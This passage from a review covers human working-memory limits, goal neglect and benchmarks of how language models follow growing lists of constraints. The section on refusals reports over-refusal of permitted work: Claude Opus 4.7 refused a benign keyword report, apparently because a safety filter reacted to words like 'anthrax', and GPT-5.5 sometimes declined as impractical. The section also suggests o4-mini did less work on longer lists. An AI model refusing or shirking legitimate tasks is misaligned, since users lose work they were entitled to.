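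- It could identify tones up to a limit of about 2.5 bits, and widening the range of tones barely changed this. Like people, it was more precise when the tones were close together than when the set included distant ones.
- When estimating the number of objects in a display, it was fast and accurate up to about three, then became slower and less accurate.

One mechanism fits all three, which supports the theory. Frankland and colleagues also based the codes on measurements of how finely people distinguish positions, colours and tones, which left them less room to adjust the codes to get the right answer. But they used a Hopfield network, a type of memory that breaks down when it stores too many patterns for its size, even if those patterns have nothing in common. Some of the limit may therefore come from their choice of network. However, they got similar results when they stored the links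 differently, and the simpler simulation doesn't use a Hopfield network.

The trade-off also depends on noise. If μ is very small, two distant items both score almost zero, but the closer one still scores slightly higher. A system without noise could use that difference to judge similarity and would never confuse two items, so it could do both tasks well. Frankland and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that a tiny amount of noise is enough to create the trade-off. In an earlier version, they included no noise, and the effect arose because the computer rounded very small numbers. They regard this as support for the theory, because no physical system has unlimited precision. In the second version, they promised a fuller analysis of noise in a later update.

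Two other papers question assumptions behind these theories. Bao, Hardman and colleagues (2025), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits are More Important than Feature Similarity*, studied people remembering two streams of visual information and concluded that the number of items mattered more than how similar they were. This weakens the case for a theory that attributes many errors to similarity, although shared parts could still cause confusion between dissimilar items. Dubova and Sloman (2026), in *Excess Capacity Learning*, question whether human learners economise at all. They argue that people may use more representational resources than a task requires and still predict well, as large neural networks do.

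Dedicated codes would naturally explain why people with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 tones, an ability Miller couldn't account for. But some experiments on identifying tones lasted for weeks, and it isn't clear why that much practice wouldn't give ordinary listeners dedicated codes for a handful of tones.

The theory has changed across versions of the preprint. The early version, by Frankland, Webb and Cohen, was subtitled *Capacity Limits are the Curse of Compositionality* and concentrated on the drawbacks of recombining parts. The second version, which added Richard Lewis as an author, gave similarity a larger role and described the trade-off as one between how efficiently a system represents the world and how much it can process at once. The latest version of *No Coincidence, George* describes it more simply, as a trade-off between reusing representations in new settings and processing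 many of them in parallel. Dubova and Sloman's objection applies less to this wording, because a system with spare resources may still use overlapping codes to generalise. The latest version also calls the theory a "potential explanation" and applies it to the number of tasks a person can do at once.

Musslick and Jonathan Cohen describe models of multitasking in which tasks that share representations are quicker to learn but harder to perform at the same time. For example, naming a square's colour and naming its shape both use the representations of speech sounds, so a person has to say the two words one after the other.

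All these tasks require people to keep items or responses apart, whereas the bar graphs of Halford and colleagues required them to work out how four variables affect one another. Confusion between overlapping codes might explain the limit on that task too, but the simulations don't show it.

### Learning to use memory

Miller thought the limit could come from learning or from the design of the nervous system. Michael Frank's group at Brown University has tried to find out which by building networks with plenty of storage and testing whether they learn to use it.

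Soni and Frank simulated the prefrontal cortex, which holds information in separate stores, and the basal ganglia, which control what goes into each store and what comes out. The simulated network had to learn this control by trial and error on the coloured-bar task. It received a reward after a correct answer, but the reward didn't show which earlier decisions had led to it. Storing a colour in the third store is useful only if the network later reads from that store, so it has to learn both decisions together, and adding stores increases the number of possible combinations.

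As a result, extra storage helped little. With four bars to remember, a network with eight stores answered no more precisely than one with only two stores that could merge similar colours, though it guessed slightly less often. The eight-store network often read from several stores at once, 2.53 on average, and blended their contents. When a network without merging had fewer stores than bars, it sometimes left a store empty. It had to guess the colours of the bars it couldn't hold, and the resulting errors made it less likely to store any colour, including those it could have remembered.

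Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, trained a transformer that had no storage limit because it could look back at everything it had seen. They varied only how many symbols it had to track at once, controlling for how complicated the task looked. Learning became harder as the number of symbols increased. Lack of space can't explain this, so they suggest that human limits may also have arisen from the difficulty of learning to manage memory.

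Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*. Each symbol came with a label for one of the registers, which are named storage slots, and an instruction to store or ignore it. The transformer had to report whether the symbol matched the last one stored in that register, then store the new symbol if instructed. Accuracy averaged about 98% with two registers and fell to 95.4% with three. Training for twice as long made little difference, but transformers that had first learned the two-register task scored above 95% on three registers within the first few rounds of training.

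The kind of practice also mattered. In one easier version of the two-register task, each register had its own set of symbols, so a transformer could do well without learning to track registers in general. A transformer trained this way scored 77.2% on new pairings of symbols and registers, while transformers trained on a mix of nearly all the pairings scored 99.7% on the ones they hadn't seen. Training with separate symbols also prepared transformers much less well for three registers.

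The fall from 98% to 95.4% is far smaller than the drop seen in people, and these were very small networks. The simulations show that learning to manage memory gets harder as items are added, but they don't explain why adults can still handle only about four items after decades of practice.

Results from neural networks make it harder to separate the capacity account from the training-distribution account. A network can fail with three registers, even after more of the same training, while an identical network succeeds after starting with two. The first network's failure therefore doesn't show that it lacked the capacity. In people, too, a lack of improvement with practice wouldn't prove that the limit is built in, because they may have practised in the wrong way.

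Improvement wouldn't prove that capacity had grown, either. If Frankland and colleagues are right, practice can create dedicated codes for the combinations people have rehearsed and leave them just as limited with new ones. An experimenter who trains people to follow eight rules together would therefore have to test them on eight rules they have never seen combined. Improvement on the new set would suggest that they had learned to manage more at once, while improvement only on the practised set would suggest that they had turned it into a chunk.

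## Why do people break rules they can recite?

People sometimes recite every rule of a task correctly and still ignore one. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria saw an extreme form of this in patients with frontal lobe damage. When a light came on, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" but not try to raise it. Baddeley and Duncan, in *The central executive component of working memory*, describe another patient, who was given scissors and string and asked not to cut the string yet. The patient began cutting at once, and carried on while saying "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

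People, including healthy adults, sometimes disregard a requirement they have understood. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) called this goal neglect in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*. A language model fails in an outwardly similar way when an instruction in its prompt has no visible effect on its answer.

### Missing a plus or a minus

The original test of goal neglect is a letter-monitoring task. Baddeley and Duncan describe an early version, in which each trial takes about six seconds:

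1. The screen shows WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT.
2. Ten pairs of characters flash up side by side, with a new pair every 0.4 seconds. The person reads out any letters on the chosen side and ignores numbers.
3. A plus or minus sign appears in the middle for 0.2 seconds. Plus means "watch the right from now on", and minus means "watch the left".
4. Three more pairs follow, two of them letters.

The sign required a change of side on only half the trials, so someone who ignored it would still be right half the time. To catch this, the experimenters grouped the trials in fours. To pass a group, a person had to be right on at least one trial that required a change and at least one that didn't.

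Researchers tested 90 adults aged 29 to 47. After a practice trial, they asked each person what the signs meant and repeated the rule until the person answered correctly. They also left paper labels on the table, MINUS on the left and PLUS on the right. Even so, 15 people failed all of the first three groups of trials. All 15 ignored the sign, and 14 of them stayed on the side where they had started. When asked for the rule again afterwards, all 15 stated it correctly.

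Many of these people switched sides once the experimenters drew attention to the sign, so they had not been too slow to do it. Seven of the 15 soon began following the rule after repeating it and, in some cases, answering questions about the sign after every trial. In a later experiment with 41 people aged 60 to 70, the experimenters eventually pointed out each mistake, and everyone was using the sign correctly by the end. The number of rules had stayed the same, so these recoveries are good evidence for the attention account.

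Baddeley and Duncan also tried adding to the instructions. They asked 38 adults to do the letter task while pressing a key whenever a dot appeared above or below the letters. People who heard about the dots last missed an average of 6.6 dots in the first block of trials, compared with 3.2 for people who heard about them first. Everyone could state the dot rule. The order didn't affect how often people neglected the plus and minus signs, perhaps because the sign rule came after a lot of other material either way. The groups were small, and Baddeley and Duncan said the result needed repeating.

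### An extra rule that nobody used

Adding instructions usually makes a task harder both to learn and to carry out. *Goal neglect and Spearman's g* (Duncan and colleagues, 2008) separated these two effects. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes one of the experiments. People saw pairs of digits, each inside a coloured shape. They pressed a key on the side of the larger digit if the two shapes matched in either colour or form, but not both. Otherwise, they did nothing.

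One group also learned and practised a rule to add any digits that appeared without shapes and say the total. The experimenters then told this group that no such digits would appear in the main part of the experiment, and none did. Both groups therefore performed the same task, but the group with the extra rule was much more likely to neglect one of the other rules. For example, when there was a double match, people often pressed the key as if it were a single match.

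Neglect thus increased with the total complexity of the instructions, not with the demands of the moment. Duncan and colleagues proposed that people build a mental representation of all the rules, a "task model", as they listen to the instructions, and that the rules compete for limited room in it. This is a version of the capacity account, but the store would have to be unlike ordinary working memory, because it would hold a whole set of instructions for the length of an experiment, including rules that people know they won't need.

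*Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure* (Biondo, 2017) found the same effect in 64 adults with a different task. Participants judged whether faces looked happy or sad, and occasional cues signalled a switch to another rule. People who had learned an extra rule neglected more cues than people who hadn't, even if they never had to use it. Having to use it made no measurable difference to neglect, but it didn't make people slower or less accurate on the ordinary trials either, so the extra rule may have been too easy to test whether the demands of carrying out the task matter.

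Making the cue harder to recognise did increase errors. Among people who had learned the extra rule but never used it, the median number of errors was five when the cue had no obvious link to the rule it signalled, and one when the link was clear. A limit on the task model can't be the whole explanation, because the rules were the same and only the cues differed.

### Extra rules in the same part of a task

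Bhandari and Duncan questioned whether the total mattered, because people normally divide a complex task into parts. They gave adults tasks with two parts and mixed the trials in random order. In one part, the person saw a picture of a motorbike with two letters below it and had to touch the lower-case letter. If a dot appeared under that letter, the person had to touch the dot instead. The other part had a similar rule and exception for a picture of a book.

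Either part could also have a complex version with four pictures, in which a plus or minus sign showed which side to look at. The person then had to pick the motorbike, not the car, on that side before dealing with the letters. The experimenters could therefore add the same number of rules either to the part with an exception or to the other part. People had up to 20 seconds for each response, so they weren't rushed, and they had to repeat all the rules correctly before starting.

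Across two experiments with 80 people, accuracy on the exceptions was 92.4% when the extra rules were in the other part and 82.8% when they were in the same part. The demands of each trial again had little effect. In some blocks, the experimenters showed only one picture on half of the complex part's trials, so there was nothing to choose. In the first experiment, accuracy on exceptions was 84.0% on those trials and 81.4% on the full ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

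The extra rules made the exception harder to follow, mainly when they belonged to the same part of the task. Relational complexity wouldn't predict this for someone who takes the decisions one at a time, because the extra rules were independent of the exception. Choosing the right picture has no bearing on whether there is a dot under a letter. Bhandari and Duncan suggest that people must isolate the few rules relevant to each decision, and that closely linked rules are harder to separate.

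The order of the instructions made almost no difference to performance in the second experiment. Half the participants heard all the rules for one part of the task before the rules for the other, while the rest heard them interleaved step by step. People who heard the interleaved version often regrouped the rules by part when repeating them. Performance seems to depend instead on how the task itself divides.

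In many of the worst failures, people confused parts of the rules rather than ignoring a rule. In the second experiment, people got half or fewer of the exceptions right in 48 cases. They ignored the symbol marking the exception in only 6 of these. In 37, they mixed up the two symbols or used a response that belonged to the other part or to an earlier task. These mix-ups look like the binding errors in Oberauer's word lists, where people remembered the words but not their places. In 23 of the 48 cases, the person's description of the rules afterwards contained the mistake, so ordinary forgetting could explain nearly half. The difference between 92.4% and 82.8% remains after excluding such cases.

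Even a correct recital is weaker evidence than it appears, because a question can prompt someone to recall a rule that wouldn't otherwise have come to mind. The experimenters asked questions such as "What do you do when you see a dot below the lower case letter?", which supplied the cue and required only the response. During the task, the person had to notice the dot and realise that it mattered.

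### Intelligence, memory span and practice

Fluid intelligence predicts who will neglect a rule. In the experiment with 90 adults, almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a reasoning test ignored the plus and minus signs throughout the first block, while nobody who scored more than one above average did. But few people were at either extreme, and the overall correlation was a modest 0.38. Frontal damage had a similar effect, with 5 of 7 patients ignoring the signs.

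Fluid intelligence predicts rule-following better than memory span does. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues taught 88 adults two tasks with five rules each (*Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, 2012). Success in following the rules correlated at 0.57 with fluid intelligence, but only between 0.26 and 0.42 with four standard tests of memory, including digit span. For 28% of the rules, people got fewer than a quarter of trials right, but in 65% of those cases they could still state the rule at the end. Excluding the rules each person had misremembered didn't change the correlation with fluid intelligence.

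Other researchers put more weight on working memory. Biondo describes experiments by Michael Kane and Randall Engle in which people named the colour of a word's ink, which is hard when the word "red" appears in blue. When such conflicts were rare, people with lower working memory capacity were more likely to read the word by mistake. When conflicts were common, they were only slower. Frequent conflicts apparently reminded people of the rule, so they had less need to keep it in mind. Kane and Engle measured capacity with tasks that demand concentration as well as storage, so this result is compatible with the attention account.

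Practice can entrench a habit of following a rule or of breaking it. In the letter task, 60 of the 90 adults passed the first group of four trials, and 14 of the other 30 passed the second. Only one of the remaining 16 passed the third. People who had passed once rarely failed afterwards, but those who hadn't were unlikely to correct themselves without a prompt.

Bhandari and Duncan traced how the habit forms. In the cases of serious failure, people responded correctly about 40% of the time at first, but this fell almost to zero over roughly the first ten trials as they settled on one wrong response. Selecting cases of failure guarantees low scores overall, but it doesn't explain this decline. These people were evidently able to respond correctly, and repetition without feedback made them less likely to do so.

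Biondo found that people made more errors, and made them later, when a task combined long practice with rare exceptions. Practising the routine part of a task is therefore poor preparation for a rule that seldom applies. This gives the training-distribution account some support in people, although the practice that matters here is with the neglected rule rather than with many rules.

### Following spoken steps

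People given a list of spoken instructions often forget the steps themselves. In *Following instructions from working memory*, Jaroslawska, Gathercole and colleagues (2016) tested 60 children aged seven to nine with instructions such as "Touch the red ruler and then pick up the yellow folder". Each child started with one-action sequences, and the length increased by one action after every six sequences, up to six actions. Testing stopped once a child got three sequences of the same length wrong.

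How well a child appears to do depends on the scoring. Jaroslawska and colleagues gave separate marks for each action, colour and object, so a child who picked up the ruler and touched the folder would earn four marks out of six without carrying out either step correctly. In *Action-Based Encoding Improves Instruction Following in Children and Adolescents*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) counted a step only if the action and object were both right and in the right place. Both teams combined sequences of different lengths into one score for each child, which measures overall performance but not how much accuracy fell with each extra step. Yao and colleagues also gave 40 adolescents sequences of exactly four steps. Accuracy varied strongly with a step's position, and those who repeated the sequence aloud were markedly more accurate on the early steps.

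Children remember instructions better when they act them out than when they repeat them, by 1.13 standard deviations in the experiment by Jaroslawska and colleagues. Performing each step when they first heard it also helped, by 1.51 standard deviations when they later repeated the sequence and 0.49 when they acted it out. Reading each step after hearing it didn't help, so the benefit can't come simply from encountering each step twice.

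Jaroslawska and colleagues suggest that planning or performing a movement leaves a trace in a short-term store for actions, separate from the memory of the words. Li, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *Translating words into actions in working memory*, tested this idea by having people make repetitive movements during the task. The advantage of acting out the instructions shrank, as expected if both kinds of movement compete for the same store.

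If both benefits come from one store, children who have already performed the steps should gain less from acting them out again. Jaroslawska and colleagues found this. Yao and colleagues did not, in either children or adolescents, but with only about 20 participants in each recall group, they could have missed a modest reduction. They also found that acting out the sequence helped adolescents most with the later steps, and that watching someone else perform the steps worked about as well as performing them.

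Memory storage matters more in following spoken instructions than in goal neglect. *Following instructions in a virtual school* (Jaroslawska, Gathercole and colleagues, 2015) found that verbal working memory was closely linked to how well 42 children followed spoken commands, both with real objects and in a simulated school building. But the same child can follow more steps when a plan of movement supplements the words.

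## How fast do language models fail as instructions are added?

A language model follows a smaller share of its instructions as the list grows. It doesn't normally lose a written instruction the way a child may forget the fourth of six spoken steps, because the text stays in its input. The rate of decline varies enormously between tests. Once there were seven rules, the strongest of the 15 models that Vasileva tested met all of them less than half the time. In Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included about 99% of 5,000 required keywords. The results differ partly because the models differ, but also because the tests use different kinds of rules and score answers differently.

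### From one instruction to ten

FollowBench, which Yuxin Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to measure the decline. It adds constraints to a request one at a time, up to five, and uses an AI model to mark the answers. Harada and colleagues point out that its set of mixed constraints has only 17 requests at each level, and that models sometimes scored better with more constraints than with fewer.

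Harada and colleagues built two larger benchmarks in which the task stays the same while the number of instructions changes. For ManyIFEval, they took 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about getting a good night's sleep, and added between one and ten instructions from a pool of 15. The instructions might require exactly two bullet points, at least 400 words and six or more uses of the letter m. They left out incompatible combinations and used a program to check whether each instruction was followed. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

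| Model | All met, 1 instruction | All met, 5 | All met, 10 | Per-constraint rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 90% | 78% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 72% | 48% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 57% | 21% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 40% | 2% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 8% | 0% | 55% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B scored almost the same with one instruction but far apart with ten, so a test with one instruction is a poor guide to how well a model will follow many. The best results came from o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its score with ten instructions rose from 53% at the lowest reasoning effort to 78% at the highest.

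StyleMBPP applies the same design to programming. Each of its 500 short Python problems comes with one to six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed a single rule 96% of the time but all six only 1% of the time, even though adding rules had little effect on whether the models' code worked. A 79-character limit on line length accounted for much of the drop. Claude kept to it in 97% of programs when it was the only rule, but in 2% when the other five were present.

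The rule requiring a notice of the MIT licence, a standard software licence, may be responsible. In its usual layout, the licence's longest lines have 78 characters, and turning them into Python comments adds a hash sign and a space, making 80. If so, this rule interacts with the line-length rule, although Harada and colleagues had chosen the rules as compatible. The intermediate scores fit this explanation. One-third of the possible sets of five rules leave out one of these two, and Claude met all five rules in 29% of problems. It was still possible to follow both, since GPT-4o met all six rules 68% of the time.

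Harada and colleagues also tried to predict the all-satisfied rate from the number of instructions alone. They used logistic regression, which assumes that every added instruction multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If P is the chance of meeting all n instructions, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × n,

where a and b are numbers that the researchers estimate from a model's earlier results. For new combinations of ten writing instructions, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. They were much worse when the researchers had to extrapolate. With results for up to five instructions, the error at ten was 15 points, and with results for up to nine it was 3. About 500 answers were enough for a stable estimate. A developer can therefore forecast failures cheaply within the range already tested, but the formula gives no reason for the decline.

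### When an AI model marks the answers

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a text follows rules such as "use a friendly tone", because a program can't check them the way it can count bullet points. The judge's mistakes can alter how the measured failure rate changes as instructions are added.

Harada and colleagues checked GPT-4o's answers with a program and with GPT-4o itself as a judge. With five instructions, the program found that 57.4% of answers met every rule, while the judge passed 81.5%. With ten, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%. The pass rate therefore fell by 36 points when measured by the program, but by only 16 when measured by the judge.

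The judge may have been equally lenient at both loads, since the gap amounts to about 56% of the rule-breaking answers at each. More answers broke a rule at ten instructions, so the same leniency would inflate the score more. This is a serious problem for any study of constraint load, because the scores are least reliable where the most answers fail.

Judges can also be too strict. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-oss-120B as a judge on answers that other models had written either to follow a rule or to break it. Checking one rule at a time, it caught 98.8% of the violations but wrongly rejected 11.5% of the answers meant to comply. If these errors were independent, an answer that met three rules would pass all three checks only 69% of the time. The deliberate violations were probably easier to spot than a near miss, such as 51 words where the rule requires 50.

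### Five hundred keywords, then five thousand

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested much longer lists in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, using one simple kind of rule. Their benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes particular words, such as "accountability". The number of required words rises from 10 to 500 in steps of ten, and a program checks the report for each exact word. They tested 20 models five times at each length and reported the per-constraint rate.

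| Model | 10 keywords | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed almost perfect up to 150 keywords or more and then fell (threshold decay). GPT-4.1 lost accuracy at a fairly steady rate (linear decay). Claude 3.5 Haiku fell steeply at first and then levelled off at a low accuracy (exponential decay). When there were many keywords, most errors were missing keywords, though models sometimes used a related form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". Models also tended to miss keywords later in the list, especially when the list had 150 to 200 keywords.

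Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 40 keywords whether the list had 50, 100, 250 or 500. This may reflect the length of its reports rather than a limit on how many keywords it can keep track of. It took 11 or 12 seconds each time, which suggests that the reports were about equally long, and a report of fixed length has room for only so many keywords.

Averages can also hide large differences between runs. Llama 4 Maverick included 27.7% of 500 keywords on average, but the standard deviation across its five runs was 40 percentage points. It must have included most of the keywords in at least one run and very few in others.

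By May 2026, this test had become too easy. Arize reran it with three of the original models and got similar curves, within about 10 points at 500 keywords. Newer models included all 500, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words and lengthened the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss keywords at about 750 and left out nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000, though erratically. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.

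Arize has a commercial interest in its article's conclusion that developers' main problem is now verification, because it sells software for evaluating AI systems. The article's figures are more credible because Arize replicated the older curves and published its code and data. However, Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 in the whole project, so each point on that model's curve comes from few reports.

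It is unclear how far the result extends to other rules. Including a keyword is an easy constraint and, like including "budget" in the 50-word paragraph, nearly independent of the other constraints. Arize treats the task as a stand-in for instructions in general but says it has not proved that it is one.

### Eighty mixed rules

Two months later, Eliav (2026) got a very different result in *Prompt Design at Scale*. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules applied every time: a word-count range, a fixed number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked the essays, and the main measure was the share that followed every rule.

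Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate with 40 rules, at 31%. With 80 rules, 4 of the 800 essays from all five models met every rule, and with 120 and 160 none did.

Scoring explains part of the difference from Arize's results. A report with 99% of 5,000 keywords still breaks 50 rules, so it would count as a failure in Eliav's experiment. But Arize's newer models included every keyword when given 500, so they would have passed under either measure. The rules and models must therefore matter too. Eliav's essays had to stay within a word range no matter how many required words they had to include, and adding one late may push an essay over the limit. Eliav also used different models and ran two of them, both Qwen models, with reasoning switched off.

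Sonnet 5 declined faster than a constant success rate per rule would predict. If it had followed each of 40 rules as reliably as it followed each of ten, it would have followed all 40 about 77% of the time. It did so 24% of the time, even though the added rules were the easier kind.

Eliav also tested whether presentation could prevent the decline. The rules appeared as a formatted list, plain text, continuous prose or a table. They were either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. No format was reliably best, and none prevented the collapse at 80 rules. Moving the rules changed the per-constraint rate at 160 rules by up to 8.7 points, but putting them in the user's message helped two models and hurt two others.

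### Refusals, exhausted budgets and missing essays

Some failures at high loads have little to do with forgetting a rule. In Arize's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to write the report. Arize believes a safety filter reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", which become more likely as the list grows. Arize removed suspicious words and retried many requests. GPT-5.5 sometimes started a report, then stopped and replied that 4,000 exact terms wouldn't fit into a coherent report within its practical limits.

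Models also have a limit on how much text they can produce, including their reasoning. With more than 5,000 keywords, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used the whole allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Eliav found a similar problem in Gemini 3.5 Flash with far fewer instructions. When 40 or more rules appeared as prose or a table, the visible answer often contained only the end of what looked like the model's check of the rules, and no essay.

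OpenAI's o4-mini may have failed by doing too little work. In IFScale, it included about 217 keywords when the list had 250, but only about 172 when the list had 500, and its average time fell from 436 seconds to 29. Limited storage capacity can't by itself explain why the model included fewer keywords and finished sooner when the list was longer.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues retried refusals, bare lists of keywords and incoherent reports, so their curves show how well models followed the rules when they produced a usable report. A user who needs the report would count a refusal as a failure. But including refusals in the same curve would make the capacity and attention accounts harder to test, because a safety filter can block a request that the model could have completed.

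### More realistic rules and newer models

*AGENTIF* (2025) is a benchmark of instructions for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Its instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and models rarely follow the longest ones perfectly.

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on rules that a business might use. The models wrote texts such as marketing emails under 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21, including short paragraphs, a given tone and evidence for every claim. The average share of constraints met fluctuated as the number of constraints rose from 7 to 15, then dropped for nearly all the models above 15, most steeply for two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

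Some of these rules conflict. For example, models that had to use given keywords were less likely to achieve the required reading ease. Any two rules appear together in about 5% of random sets of five but 90% of sets of twenty, so the longest lists contain nearly every possible conflict. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) also attributes an important part of the decline up to ten instructions to growing conflict between them. A curve from randomly combined rules therefore reflects both the number of rules and how much they conflict. The experiment by Purpura and colleagues also used an AI judge to assess whether responses followed the rules about meaning and business claims. The judge agreed with two human experts 82% and 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 94% of the time.

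Newer models still lose accuracy as rules are added, but the strongest lose little when each rule applies to one part of a document. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) gave models an outline and attached up to 80 constraints to its sections. One section might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The score is close to the share of constraints met, but 10% of it depends on following the outline. On short documents, GPT-5.5 fell from 97% with the fewest rules per section to 93% with the most, GPT-5.6 Sol from 95% to 92%, and Claude Fable 5 from 92% to 81%. The much smaller GPT-5 nano fell from 71% to 47%.

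Adding rules elsewhere in the document also lowered a section's score, even when the number of rules in that section stayed the same. The score fell by about 1.5 points per step for GPT-5.5 and 5.5 points per step for GPT-5 nano.

Eight of the nine main models did worse when every rule applied to the whole document, while GPT-5 nano did better. These tasks had far fewer rules, yet no model scored above 85% on them, and GPT-5.5 averaged 71%. Goldstein and colleagues found that the number of rules didn't explain the drop. Rules for the whole text must all hold in the same place, so they can clash more easily than rules for separate sections. Some sets of rules may be impossible to satisfy, because the program that creates the tasks doesn't check all the rules against one another. An AI judge marks compliance with many of the rules, and it agreed only moderately with human markers.

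### Rules that must last for 50 turns

A rule can also fail because it has to stay in force for a long time. Canaverde and colleagues simulated 1,400 conversations in which a user asks 50 questions and expects the model to keep following as many as three rules. The rules, such as avoiding pronouns, came from real conversations. They tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They counted a reply as successful only if it followed every rule then in force.

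Between the first reply and the fiftieth, average success fell by 26 points when the user gave one rule at the start and by 38 points when the user gave three. It fell by 63 points when the user began with one rule and added two more later. Part of this last drop is inevitable, because meeting three rules is harder than meeting one. But once the third rule had been added, success was lower than in conversations that had three rules from the start. Gemini, the best model overall, lost 25 points with three rules from the start and 40 when they were added one by one.

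Length alone doesn't explain these failures. When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, success returned to about its original level, even late in the conversation, and then fell faster than it had the first time. In some long conversations, the early messages no longer fit in the model's input, so it couldn't have followed a rule stated there. But Canaverde and colleagues also ran a version with frequent changes, in which every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns, and average success still fell by 27 points.

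## Do constraints interfere with one another, or do small failure rates just multiply?

A model that follows one rule well may fail with ten because each rule adds another chance to fail. If it follows each rule independently with probability p, it follows all n rules with probability p^n. The rules may also interfere, so that adding one makes the others harder to follow. Vasileva argues for multiplication, while Elder and colleagues attribute much of the decline to conflict between instructions. The difference matters to people writing instructions because deleting a bad rule can make several others easier to follow if rules interfere, but only removes that rule's own chance of failure if they don't.

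### Thirty-six kinds of rule, up to twelve at a time

In Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a program draws between 1 and 12 rules from the pool of 36, puts them in random order and adds them to a request, such as one for a short essay about renewable energy. Some rules only require avoiding one word, while others require solving a logic puzzle and giving the solution in JSON, a strict format for structured data. The values in the rules come from the same ranges however many rules are drawn (a word-count target is always between 40 and 60, for example), so longer lists don't contain harder versions of the same rules. Each of the 15 models received about 4,500 requests, and programs made 369,753 checks in all.

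Averaged over the models, the per-constraint rate with k rules closely follows

rate(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1).

Each added rule therefore lowers the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to results for one to eight rules, and its predictions for nine to twelve rules were off by an average of 0.2 percentage points. With eight rules, models met 40.7% of the rules on average but met all eight in 5.7% of answers.

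Vasileva tested whether failures occur together by calculating a correlation for each of 601 pairs of rules. It is 1 if a model always breaks both rules or neither, and 0 if breaking one is unrelated to breaking the other. The average was 0.067, and more than half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between rules that depend on the same part of the text. For example, an acrostic rule requires the first letters of the sentences to spell a given word, so an answer with too few sentences breaks both that rule and a rule on sentence count. Vasileva concludes that failures accumulate almost independently, and that choosing compatible rules would not prevent the collapse.

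As rules are added, models' success falls much faster on some rules than on others. On structural rules, such as exact counts of words or sentences, models lost about 7.3% of their single-rule success rate with each added rule, compared with 3.6% on rules about particular words and letters. Success on a ban on repeating any word was among the fastest to fall, while success on a ban on one particular word hardly fell. Success also tended to fall faster on rules that models came close to meeting but failed. With partial credit, models scored 78.6% on never repeating a word, but fully met the rule only 28.4% of the time. Vasileva takes this as a sign that such rules need sustained tracking, and that other rules use up whatever the tracking requires.

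Interference could produce the same pattern. A rule against repeating any word is easy to follow in a 20-word text and very hard in an 80-word one. If other rules require three paragraphs or long sentences, the text gets longer and the no-repeat rule becomes harder to follow.

### Multiplication can't lower the per-constraint rate

The per-constraint success rate fell from 72% to 29% with twelve rules. If added rules only created more chances to fail, it would have stayed at 72%. The cause of the fall is still unknown, but Vasileva's checks rule out some simple explanations. The rules in longer lists were no harder individually, judging by how often models followed them when each was given alone, and a rule's position in the list made almost no difference.

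The correlations show whether two rules fail in the same answers, not whether one rule makes the other harder to follow. Suppose a model follows each of two rules 90% of the time when given that rule alone, but only 70% of the time when given both. If failures on the two rules are independent, their correlation is zero, but the model follows both rules only 49% of the time, rather than the 81% expected without interference. Vasileva's result is therefore compatible with a lot of interference, as long as it affects all the rules in a list about equally.

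The design also removed the pairs most likely to interfere. Vasileva first screened candidate rules for how well they combined with the rest. One candidate required sentence lengths to follow the Fibonacci sequence, which would have fixed the number, length and order of the sentences, so Vasileva replaced it with a looser version. The program then rejected any set of rules it recognised as impossible. These choices are sensible for a test of constraint load, but they mean that near-independence can be claimed only for this pool of rules.

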